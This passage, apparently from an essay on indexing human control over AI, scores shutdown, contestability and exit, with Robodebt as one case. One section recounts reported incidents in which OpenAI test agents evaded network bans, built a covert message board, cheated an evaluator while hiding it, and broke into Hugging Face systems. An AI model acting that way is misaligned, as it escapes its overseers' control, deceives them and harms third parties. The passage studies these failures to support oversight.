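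Article 14 was due to apply to most of these systems from August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026, as the National Law Review reported that month. It moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. A coder scoring an EU country in 2026 should therefore not count Article 14 as a duty in force. Even when it applies, it will guarantee a score of 2 at most on the illustrative scale, because it does not require anyone to run a shutdown drill.

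In July 2026 two members of the US Congress proposed something similar, introducing a bill that would require the largest developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical capability to "throttle, suspend or shut them down", according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*.

Some companies have written the thin definition into rules for their models. On September 14, 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct for its models and opened it to six weeks of public comment. As Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise it, the code forbids the models to resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. The rule against resisting shutdown would help with halting a system, and the rule against hidden reasoning would help with detection, but neither gives anyone the authority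 to decide. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the shutdown rule the right one for the machine but ask who holds the switch and who decides to use it.

### Technical and institutional control

Their answer separates two kinds of control. Technical control means that people can monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. A company could have a perfect shutdown procedure but no institutional control if the only person allowed to use it reported to an executive whose bonus depended on the launch. A company could also have institutional control without technical control, because even a brave and well-informed manager cannot stop a system that ignores the order.

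Of the four steps, the halt is mostly technical and the decision is mostly institutional. Detection depends on both technology and institutions, because a warning does nothing until someone with enough time and knowledge reads it. A coder who tested only the technology would miss the institutional failures of control.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer, funder, regulator and user of advanced AI to say publicly who can say no. Each answer must include the person who owns the decision, the date the arrangement began, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that people have used or tested under independent observation. They would let an organisation that has neither used nor tested a stop say so, and would prefer "we have not yet stopped anything" to a description of a process. They regard a stop authority that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". The illustrative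 scale draws the same distinction between 2 and 3.

Their definition of control goes slightly beyond the thin one, because it includes accountability for failing to act and the ability to challenge a decision. The challengers are mostly staff and outside supervisors, though, so a patient in the eastern districts would gain no right of appeal. The paper gives no evidence that its proposals would work. It supports them by analogy with fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to quarantine, but they admit that advanced AI differs from each of these in some way. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind. The demand that a stop has been used or tested is convincing without the analogies, because coders need something they can check.

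### Coding the OpenAI agent incident

Between May and July 2026, OpenAI lost control of AI agents it was testing for hacking ability. According to the UN panel's page on its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the agents bypassed network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. No human directed the individual steps. dpa-AFX reported in *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in the period investigators examined.

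According to OpenAI's own technical report, published on August 26, by May 26 agents had reached the open internet and an internal team had noticed (Metz and Stone, *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*). OpenAI disallowed the access, but agents kept getting online through May and June. In early July, their heavy use of an internal service caused an outage. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know that agents had been using the service as a message board (Engadget, *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the board, but the agents built another within days of the evaluations restarting.

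The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. Hugging Face contained the attack and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and began to revoke the affected credentials. On July 20, it asked Hugging Face for help revoking others and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were dealing with the same incident. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

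The scores below illustrate one way to rate OpenAI's control over its test agents in that period on the five-point scale. Another coder could reasonably score it differently.

| Step | Main evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Staff saw internet access by May 26 but did not understand its wider significance until July | 1 |
| Decide | OpenAI banned the access in May, but nobody with authority knew of the break-in while it was happening | 2 |
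| Halt | Agents got back online after the ban and rebuilt the message board after OpenAI wiped it | 1 |
| Correct | Hugging Face's credentials were already dead by July 20, but OpenAI's repairs were still plans on August 26 | 1 |

Detection is the hardest to score. An internal team spotted real misbehaviour more than six weeks before the break-in, and a generous coder could give OpenAI a 4 for that. But detection is meant to let someone act in time, and the people who needed to act did not understand what their colleagues had seen. OpenAI conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Rosenbacke and colleagues put the delay between the first visible signs and an adequate understanding at about two months, and suggest that organisations routinely record that interval.

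The decision gets a 2 because OpenAI surely had the authority, but its use was never really tested. OpenAI owned the models, the computers and the evaluation, and the ban in May suggests that its staff were willing to use their powers. But nobody with the power to intervene knew about the attack, so nobody had to choose between stopping an important evaluation and letting the attack continue. We don't know whether OpenAI's managers would have made that choice well.

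Humans ended the break-in, but they worked for the victim. Hugging Face ended it two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to a Wall Street Journal account in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Safety restrictions on the commercial American models kept Hugging Face from using them to analyse the attack, according to Straight Arrow. Hugging Face needed another AI system's help to remove the agents from its own systems, and it had no power over their runs at OpenAI. A coder who asked only whether "humans" stopped the agents would still give a high score here. An index-maker would have to decide in advance whether to count a stop made by people who are not responsible for the system.

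The correction score would probably have risen later in the year. OpenAI promised stricter network restrictions, more isolated test environments, stronger access controls and better monitoring. Once it had put these in place, the score could rise to 2, or to 3 if an outsider tested them. The failed rebuild in July is a good reason to wait for that test.

These scores cover one OpenAI test environment, where the company had deliberately switched off the usual safeguards. They are weak evidence about its public products and weaker evidence about the United States. They also depend heavily on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events from July 7 to July 13, as Fortune reports in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and the response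 on July 19, which provide most of the evidence for the detection and decision scores, fall outside that period.

People disagree about the cause. Engadget attributed the incident to failed safeguards in a test setup with limited protections. The UN panel agrees that the immediate lesson is about neglected basic cybersecurity practices, but it is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, object to calling agents "rogue" at all. They argue that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect management's decisions risk giving the company a defence.

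The scores for May to July would be the same whoever is right, since they record what people noticed, ordered and achieved. The cause matters more for what happens next. If the trouble was careless security, ordinary repairs should raise the scores quickly. If agents are learning to hide their actions, detection may be worse than any score based on known incidents can show. Nguyen and colleagues' objection is also a good argument for scoring the decision separately, because coders then have to ask what the managers knew and did.

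### The case for thinness

The incident illustrates the main attraction of the thin definition: its questions have factual answers. Coders can ask whether the agents went back online after the ban, and when someone at OpenAI understood the message board. Two coders with access to the company's records could settle most of their disagreements by checking them. But outsiders got these facts only because OpenAI published them, more than five weeks after disclosing the incident. The definition makes the facts checkable in principle, but someone still has to be able to demand them.

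The thin definition also has wide support. The EU's legislators, Microsoft AI and the UN panel all want humans to be able to stop AI systems, and so do people who want a thicker definition. An index that scored only this would offend few governments. But some of the agreement is only in wording. In September 2026, 22 countries declared that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control". Direction means getting a system to do what people want, which is more than stopping it when it does something else. The UN panel's definition of loss of control also includes directing. Some governments that would welcome a thin index may therefore think it measures more than it does.

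The strongest argument for the thin definition may be that its score gives a clear warning. If operators of the largest AI systems started to fail shutdown drills, a thin index would fall, and everyone would know what had gone wrong and roughly whom to contact. A thick average could hide the same fall, as it did in the invented history of Society C. The UN panel's brief, as quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, found that the incident exposed failures in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response. A government would want to see such failures in the score without first having to subtract the other components.

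A high thin score would be less informative than a low one. The panel stresses that stopping this incident does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents. A high score would be evidence about the systems tested, under the conditions of the test, and the index's makers would have to avoid presenting it as a forecast.

### When stopping costs too much

Suppose the AI system works well for years, and the ambulance service gradually lets its human dispatchers go. The off switch still works perfectly, so no shutdown drill would reveal that losing the dispatchers is a problem. The numbers in this table are invented.

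| | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time needed to halt the system | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Trained human dispatchers | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| Extra wait per emergency call after a halt | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Can the city stop it? (bare ability) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can the city stop it at an acceptable cost? (limit: 5 extra minutes) | Yes | Yes | No |

By 2033 the city can stop the system only in the sense that a hospital can switch off its own electricity. A failure not caused by AI shows what a sudden stop can do. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and hospitals in several countries cancelled operations.

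Dependence on an AI system also changes when a manager should stop it. Let p be the chance that a warning is genuine, H the number of deaths if it is genuine and the system keeps running, and C the number of deaths that a halt would itself cause. If a halt would prevent all H deaths, a manager who wants to minimise expected deaths should stop the system when p × H is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/H. Suppose H is 100. If a halt would cause 1 death in 2027, she should stop the system when the warning has more than a 1 percent chance of being genuine. If a halt would cause 50 deaths in 2033, that threshold rises to 50 percent. Given a warning with a 40 percent chance of being genuine, she should therefore stop the system in 2027 but let it run in 2033, even though she has the same switch and the same authority in both years.

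The five-point scale captures some of this. A stop whose consequences are too serious for anyone to accept will never reach 4, because nobody will use it under real pressure. But it can stay at 3 for years based on short drills on quiet nights. A stop with acceptable consequences can also stay at 3 if nobody has needed it yet, so the coder could not tell the two apart.

How much a company loses by stopping depends partly on how the stop is designed. US stock exchanges pause all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent during most of the trading day, as they did four times in March 2020. Traders could bear these pauses because they were short, everyone knew the rule in advance, and no one lost business to a rival who kept trading. By contrast, Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that an AI developer that pauses while others continue could lose years of work and its place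 at the frontier. A shared rule that also stopped its rivals could make the same pause affordable.

Some thin definitions already require more than the bare possibility of stopping a system. Article 14 calls for a halt in a safe state, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts control as lost when regaining it is possible but extremely costly. A defender of the thin definition could argue that stopping a system means stopping it without serious harm. Shutting down a plane's engines at 10,000 metres would not count as stopping the plane, and the pilot is in control because she can land it. By the same reasoning, halting an AI system would not count as stopping it if emergency calls went unanswered as a result.

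That is persuasive for extreme cases, but it does not keep the definition thin. The ambulance service could turn its 2033 "no" into a "yes" by hiring and training dispatchers, without any change to the AI system, the switch, the manager's authority or the results of the drills. The bottom row must therefore be measuring whether people have kept another way of doing the work, which is separate from whether they can stop and correct an AI system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists such alternatives among the things that can keep delegation from becoming permanent disempowerment. They closely resemble exit, except that in this case a whole city would be leaving.

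An index-maker could score only the bare ability to stop the system on the thin scale and publish the effects of stopping alongside it, unscored: how many calls a halt would delay, by how long, and how soon people could take over. Leaving out these effects would be a mistake, because bare ability stays at "yes" from 2027 to 2033 while the city becomes unable to manage without the system, and an index is mainly for catching slow changes like that.

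Classifying those facts as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" requires a judgement that a drill can't provide. If the limit were 3 extra minutes, the city would already have lost control in 2030. The fault harms people in the eastern districts, while a halt would slow ambulances everywhere. People in the east might accept four more minutes for everyone, and people in the west might refuse. The thin definition lets the duty manager choose between them without giving either group a way to challenge her choice.

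## Adding contestability and exit

Contestability would let people in the eastern districts appeal the duty manager's choice to someone able to overrule it, and exit would let them call a different ambulance service. Either would give them some control over what the AI system does to them, even though they could not switch it off.

### Control through the power to challenge

Some political philosophers regard the power to challenge a decision as a form of control in its own right. Pettit (2002), in *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain*, divides democracy into an electoral part and a contestatory part. He thinks a government should act only on considerations that everyone accepts as relevant to public decisions. It can fail to do so by overlooking a policy that those considerations support, or by adopting one that merely serves a majority or a well-connected elite. Elections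 help prevent governments from overlooking policies, because candidates compete to find proposals that people will back. But elections offer little protection against policies that serve only the winners. To guard against these, people need to be able to challenge particular decisions through a court, a tribunal or an ombudsman, with some prospect of success.

Pettit compares the people to the author of government policy when they vote and to its editor when they challenge it. In his terms, an editor has interventional control over a newspaper when she rejects an article, inhibitory control when reporters tone down their articles because they expect her to object, and virtual control when she prints an article unchanged but could have refused it. Similarly, a benefit claimant could have some control over an AI system without ever appealing, as long as officials know that she could appeal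 and would probably win if they were wrong.

If Pettit is right, counting appeals is a poor way to measure contestability. When nobody appeals a benefits system's decisions all year, the decisions may be excellent, or claimants may think appealing is a waste of time. A coder needs to know what happens to the people who do appeal.

Pettit lists three conditions for this kind of control. People must broadly agree on which reasons count, the government must be open about what it does and why, and people must trust whoever hears the challenges. He has governments in mind. A bank does not have to show that refusing a loan serves the common good, so a rejected borrower needs other grounds for a challenge, such as discrimination law, an error in her data or the bank's own lending criteria. His argument therefore supports contestability most strongly when the state uses AI.

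### The parts of a challenge

Kars Alfrink and colleagues applied the idea to software in *Contestable AI by Design*. They define contestable AI systems as "open and responsive to human intervention, throughout their lifecycle", and require a procedure that connects the people a system judges with the people who control it. Their framework, based on a review of earlier research, lists five features a system should have and six practices for developing it. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), a design study that builds on the framework, acknowledges that nobody has validated it and that practitioners lack the guidance and examples to apply it. The study also describes Almada's argument that people should be able to intervene while developers are building a system, not only after it has made a decision about them.

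An index-maker needs something narrower that a coder can check case by case. Suppose the woman in Society A whose loan application a model rejected could appeal. A successful challenge would have six parts:

- Notice: the bank tells her that a model was involved and how she can object.
- Reasons: the bank gives her something specific enough to dispute. She can disprove a wrong income figure, but not a remark about her "overall profile".
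- Standing: the rules let her bring the challenge, or let someone bring it for her.
- An independent reviewer: the person who hears the challenge does not answer to the lending department, and does more than run the model again.
- A remedy: the reviewer can change the decision.
- Time: all this happens before someone else buys the house she wanted.

These six parts depend on one another, so a system can look good on each and still fail most people. If each part works for 80 percent of the people who reach it, only about 26 percent get through all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

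### What European law guarantees

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

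In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. This makes it harder for lenders to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk sign whatever the model recommends, which the word "solely" seems to allow. However, the human who intervenes can be an employee of the same company, so Article 22 does not guarantee an independent reviewer.

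Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, a person who suffers serious effects can demand a clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not provide for a reviewer or a remedy.

The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in November 2025, in two bills both called the "Digital Omnibus". The bill on data law would have rewritten Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the member states' first compromise text left the change out. The bill was still under negotiation when the Council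 of the EU prepared a second compromise text for a meeting on April 24, 2026. The original Article 22 applies until the EU adopts an amendment.

The bill on AI became law in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. One of them, in Article 26(11), requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the political agreement on the bill in May included fixed starting dates for this right. For the uses that the Act lists, it presumably begins with the other duties on December 2, 2027. Coders should check separately whether the delay affects Article 86, which is outside the chapter containing those duties but depends on that chapter's classification of high-risk systems. In any case, people are unlikely to demand an explanation of an AI system's role if nobody has told them it had one. The GDPR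 already requires notice of solely automated decisions, so the lack of notice mainly affects people whose cases a human decided with AI's advice.

### Robodebt

A challenge can fail even when most of its parts are present, as Australia's Robodebt scheme showed. The scheme used a simple automated rule rather than modern AI. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government took the income employers had reported to the tax office, spread it evenly over fortnights, and compared the result with what people had reported when they claimed benefits. If the figures did not match and the person could not explain why, the government assumed it had overpaid them.

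An invented example shows the flaw. A student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Averaging her income over the whole year gives A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid by A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights, or A$2,600 in total. The government also added a 10 percent "recovery fee", so she would owe A$2,860 despite having done nothing wrong.

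The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

Officials could have stopped Robodebt at any time. *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), a speech by Justice Emilios Kyrou, who headed the tribunal that heard people's appeals, explains that in-house lawyers had warned in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. Staff had checked suspicious cases by hand before the scheme, so the department could have returned to that method. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the finding of the royal commission into the scheme that the system would stay in place "until the rules were changed by way of human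 intervention". The department owned those rules, and nothing in the software prevented officials from changing them.

The thin definition does not cover the power of the people who received Robodebt debts, and they were the ones who wanted the scheme to stop. A defender of the definition might answer that Robodebt failed at the decision step, which a thin index already scores. But that step concerns whether someone with the authority to stop a system is able to use that authority. The people with that authority had been warned and could have stopped the scheme, and they chose to continue.

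Anyone with a debt did have the right to ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal to review it. Between 2016 and 2022, by Kyrou's count, the tribunal questioned the legal basis for averaging in 431 decisions and accepted averaging in about 114. The Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gives a minister's figure of 424 for the adverse decisions. In March 2017 one tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, held that averaging was unlawful. He had invited the department to attend the hearing, but it sent written submissions that did not address whether averaging was legal.

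The department had a right to a second review by another division of the tribunal, but never used it against these decisions. The tribunal usually published second-round decisions but not first-round ones, and in May 2018 a recommendation inside the department warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". So the department accepted each loss and kept using the method on everyone else.

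| Part of a challenge | What happened under Robodebt | Did it work? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The department told people that their reported income did not match its figure | Partly |
| Reasons | People received an income figure and had to disprove it themselves | Poorly |
| Standing | Anyone with a debt could go to the tribunal | Yes |
| Independent reviewer | The tribunal questioned averaging in about four-fifths of the decisions that took a view on it | Mostly |
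| Remedy | The tribunal could set aside one person's debt, but the rule stayed | For individuals only |
| Time | The government kept raising debts by averaging alone for 32 months after Carney's decision | No |

The success rate in the table would look very good in an index, but almost nobody reached the tribunal. According to an article from the University of Sydney (2023), it dealt with only 0.05 percent of the unlawful debts. In Pettit's terms, a few people had interventional control over their own cases, but the prospect of more appeals did not inhibit the department. It feared publicity, which it could avoid without changing its policy.

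Most of the harm came after the warnings. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists about 220,000 reviews under the scheme before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards. Going to court did not immediately help either. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court in 2019, the government reduced it to zero and so avoided a ruling on the method. It conceded that November in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato.

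Later remedies were large but slow. The government promised to refund the money it had recovered, and in 2021 it settled a class action for a further A$112 million. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* describes another A$475 million in compensation, which the Federal Court approved in June 2026. People who chose an individual assessment are expected to start receiving payments in mid-2028, more than 11 years after Carney's decision.

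A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must tell ministers about systemic problems, and a senior panel can issue guidance that most other members must consider. Kyrou is confident that together these measures would stop another Robodebt, although he admits that an agency could still settle a case to avoid a ruling from the panel. The measures address the right problem, because they mean one person's successful appeal can lead to a change in the rule that harmed everyone else.

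### Leaving instead of complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Contestability is a formal kind of voice. Leaving does not require a hearing, a lawyer or a good argument, and a firm that does not read complaints may still notice that it is losing money as people leave.

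V-Dem's conceptions of democracy do not include exit. Warren (2011), in *Voting with Your Feet*, regards this kind of omission as a weakness of democratic theory. He argues that theorists often dismiss exit as suitable only for markets, although it can give people power with little effort, especially people who have no effective voice. Vallier (2018), in *Exit, Voice, and Public Reason*, similarly argues that leaving a legal order can sometimes put more pressure on a state than public deliberation does. The woman with the rejected loan may find it much easier to try another bank than to persuade the first one to change its decision.

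A person's ability to exit depends on how much money, time and trouble leaving takes, and equally on the quality of the alternative. If a bank offers human assessment only after a six-month wait, a customer has the right to leave the AI system but probably never will.

Other people's choices can also remove an exit that nobody has banned, as in Society A, where every bank uses the same model. An alternative can also disappear because too few people use it. Suppose a loan office staffed by humans costs A$300,000 a year to run, and its customers share the cost equally.

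| Customers who use the human office | Yearly cost for each |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | A$10 |
| 3,000 | A$100 |
| 300 | A$1,000 |

Each customer who moved to the AI service may have made a sensible choice, but together they raised the price of using the human office a hundredfold for those who stayed. (The figures are invented.) An index that recorded only laws and company policies would show no change, because the human office remains open to anyone who can pay.

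Some laws protect access to a human directly. Under an EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, a consumer using an online tool such as a chatbot has a right to reach a person before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Member states have had to apply it since June 19, 2026. This right is limited, because the person can explain a loan while a model still determines who gets it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended more face-to-face support for vulnerable people. The Australian government accepted all the commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle, but a coder should not treat an accepted recommendation as a legal right.

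### One person's exit and a whole society's

Individuals can sometimes opt out of an AI system even when society as a whole cannot. For example, a benefits agency might let any claimant ask for a human caseworker. It has enough caseworkers for 2,000 people a week, and about 1,500 ask, so everyone who wants a caseworker gets one. But the agency handles 100,000 cases a week. If the AI system turned out to be badly flawed and the government wanted to return to human decisions, the caseworkers could handle only 2 percent of the cases.

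The reverse is also possible. A tax office might use AI to assess everyone, with no exceptions, but keep the trained staff, readable records and written procedures it would need to return to human assessment within a month. The country could then stop using the system even though no individual taxpayer could opt out. If coders gave one score for exit, they would have to treat these very different situations as more or less the same.

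Collective exit requires skills and capacity that few people may be using at the moment, and somebody has to pay for them. Similarly, most Swedes rarely use cash, but the law requires the largest banks to provide cash services so that nearly everyone can withdraw money within 25 kilometres. By contrast, the ambulance system became harder to switch off because the city stopped paying for dispatchers it did not need day to day.

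Competition makes collective exit harder, just as it discourages an AI developer from pausing alone. A law that returned every bank to human lending officers would remove that problem among domestic banks, but they would still compete with foreign lenders. Vallier's interest in federalism suggests a partial answer. One region could return to human decisions first, and others could see how well that worked before following.

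### Draft indicators

*Responsible AI Question Bank* (2024) notes that most frameworks for responsible AI, which companies use to assess their own systems, leave out contestability or treat it as part of fairness or transparency. Its own questions cover how users can contest decisions, how an organisation reviews those challenges, and how transparent the review is. An index would also need to record what changes after someone wins a challenge. The draft indicators below are each scored from 0 to 4. "Serious decisions" are those about someone's income, housing, health, work or liberty.

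| Attribute | Question for the coder | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestability | How many people who faced serious decisions involving AI learned of its role and received reasons they could dispute? | Almost none | Almost all |
| Contestability | When an independent reviewer found an error, what did the organisation change? | Nothing | The decision, other decisions with the same error, and the rule behind them |
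| Contestability | How often did a decision take effect while a challenge was pending? | Always | Only in emergencies |
| Exit (individual) | What did test customers receive when they asked for a service without AI? | A refusal | A service of similar speed, price and quality |
| Exit (individual) | How many other providers would judge a rejected applicant using a different system or a person? | None | Most |
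| Exit (collective) | How much of its normal work could a public service do for a month without AI? | Almost none | Nearly all, in an exercise with outside observers |

An organisation that corrects only the individual decision would score 2 on the question about errors. Robodebt would therefore have scored 2 in 2017, however many people won at the tribunal. The question about pending challenges follows the royal commission's recommendation that the agency stop recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows otherwise. The index may need a separate question about standing in countries where only an individual can complain, because a group is often better placed to notice that a system is repeating a mistake.

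### Where these indicators could mislead

Governments could respond to such an index by creating many appeals that achieve nothing. Judging by Robodebt, coders should look beyond the number of appeals and the proportion that succeed. Coders could also commission test appeals, in which volunteers challenge decisions containing a known error and record whether anyone corrects it, much as a human overseer can be tested with cases that should raise an alarm. Real appeals would still be harder, because ordinary claimants have to find the error themselves. The Federal Court observed that many of the people Robodebt affected were poorly equipped to understand or challenge their debts, and said that the government should have made sure it had a legal basis before demanding money. Pettit would agree that people also need protection in advance. His tools of contestation include constitutional limits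 that prevent abuses people would otherwise have to fight one by one.

Exit raises a different problem, because when some people leave, those who remain can be worse off. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them for freight. The customers who cared most about good service switched to lorries, so the railways lost the people most likely to complain. State support also let the railways survive the lost revenue. Something similar could happen if wealthy patients paid for human doctors while everyone else used an AI system for diagnosis. The patients with the most influence over health policy would then have little reason to care whether the AI system was any good.

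This does not refute Warren, whose argument concerns people without an effective voice. A poor patient who can reach a human doctor gains more from exit than a rich one who could have called a minister. The harm Hirschman describes is greatest when influential people can afford to leave and others cannot. Coders should therefore score exit for the people who find it hardest to leave, not for the average customer. If the test customers in the table all had good incomes and fast internet connections, the index's exit score would be wrong.

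Leaving also puts pressure on an organisation only if it wants people to stay. A bank loses interest payments when a borrower leaves, but a benefits agency may save money when a claimant gives up. The problem would grow if firms came to need workers less, as Kulveit and colleagues describe. People might still benefit from escaping a particular system, but their departure would no longer influence how the organisation used AI. The draft indicators measure only whether people can leave, so a high score would not show that leaving changes anything for those who stay.

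A more basic worry is that the indicators measure consumer protection rather than human control. A country could have quick refunds, polite complaints staff and plenty of call centres staffed by people while AI systems made more and more of its important decisions in ways nobody could alter. Limiting the questions to serious decisions helps, and so does withholding the top score until a successful challenge changes the rule behind the decision. Robodebt was also more than a consumer problem, because the state used an automated rule to take money from its citizens, who could not leave the state.

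The objection is still partly right. Appeals and exits work best when a system makes a decision about an identifiable person or provides them with a service. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company needed someone to stop them. It had no decision to appeal, and it was not a customer that could take its business elsewhere.

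## Adding meaningful influence and asking whose influence counts

In a hypothetical town, an AI system drafts building plans and the council approves one a year. The council can switch the system off at any time, and has done so in unannounced drills. Anyone whose house stands in the way of a plan can appeal to an independent reviewer, and anyone who dislikes the town can afford to move to the next one. For years most residents have said in surveys and at meetings that they want cheap flats near the hospital, but every year the system proposes three office blocks and the council picks one.

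The town would score well on stopping, contestability and exit, but its residents' wishes have no effect on what gets built. An appeal would not help them, because building an office block instead of flats does not wrong anyone in particular. Thick definitions include meaningful influence to catch cases like this.

### Getting what you want and making a difference

Suppose residents of the next town also want flats, and get them because the town's AI system has calculated that flats are the most profitable thing to build. If they had wanted a park, they would still have got flats. A coder who only compared wishes with results would give this town the highest score. To measure influence, the coder has to ask whether the result would have been different if residents had wanted something else.

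Political scientists have found it hard to establish whose wishes influence policy. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States with surveys of what people on different incomes wanted. Average citizens often got their way, but their wishes seemed to make almost no difference once Gilens and Page accounted for those of affluent people and interest groups. Critics replied that middle-income and rich Americans had agreed on nearly nine-tenths of the proposals, which left few cases that could show whose wishes mattered. Coders of an AI control index would likewise learn most from cases where the public wanted one thing and the people deploying an AI system wanted another.

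A commenter under *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* raises an extreme case from Iain Banks's Culture novels. The humans in the Culture live very well but have no power over the Minds, the machines that run their civilisation, and the commenter asks whether they are empowered or pets. If the Minds changed their plans whenever the humans wanted something else, human wishes would make a difference, but only because the Minds are kind. Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. By that standard, influence counts as control only if people can enforce it, so a high score for influence would mean less in a society with a low score for the ability to stop AI systems.

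### Votes, purchases and being needed

Kulveit and colleagues' distinction between explicit and implicit mechanisms helps explain how influence could fade while formal rights stay the same. The table applies this distinction to the three systems they discuss.

| System | Explicit mechanism | Implicit mechanism | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | People choose what to buy | Firms need workers, so they have to pay and treat them well enough to keep them | AI does the work, and wages are a smaller share of income |
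| State | People vote | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate | Taxes come from AI companies, and AI systems carry out orders |
| Culture | People choose what to read and watch | Ideas need people to create and spread them, so ideas that ruin their followers tend to die out | AI systems write, select and spread much of the material |

Nobody had to design the implicit mechanisms, and they work to some extent even under dictators. In Manila in February 1986, President Ferdinand Marcos sent marines against rebel soldiers, but the marines refused to fire on the crowd protecting the rebels, and Marcos fled within days. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that strikes and civil disobedience might not work against a government that could replace people with AI workers. Such a government could even replace its own supporters.

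It is plausible that people's votes and purchases would lose their influence if nobody needed their labour, but the evidence does not show that elections would stop working. Oil states offer some evidence, since their governments can live on oil revenue and need less from taxpayers. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found no general tendency for growing reliance on natural resources to make them more authoritarian. Pensioners are another reason for doubt, since they do little paid work and yet politicians in many countries are afraid to cut their pensions, apparently because they vote. But pensioners live in states that still need most other adults to work, and no country has tested what happens when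 a government needs hardly anyone.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. They define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, and add that the goals must not be foregone conclusions. Humanity does not control the sunrise, for example, even though a goal of having the sun rise would reliably be met. The paper focuses on what people can achieve rather than what they can command, because a farmer with full control of his fields may still go hungry if he cannot cook.

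The paper lists four things that anyone needs in order to be in control. Here they are with invented examples from the town.

| Requirement | Meaning | How the town falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | People can decide what they want and change their minds | Residents cannot make cheap flats one of the system's aims |
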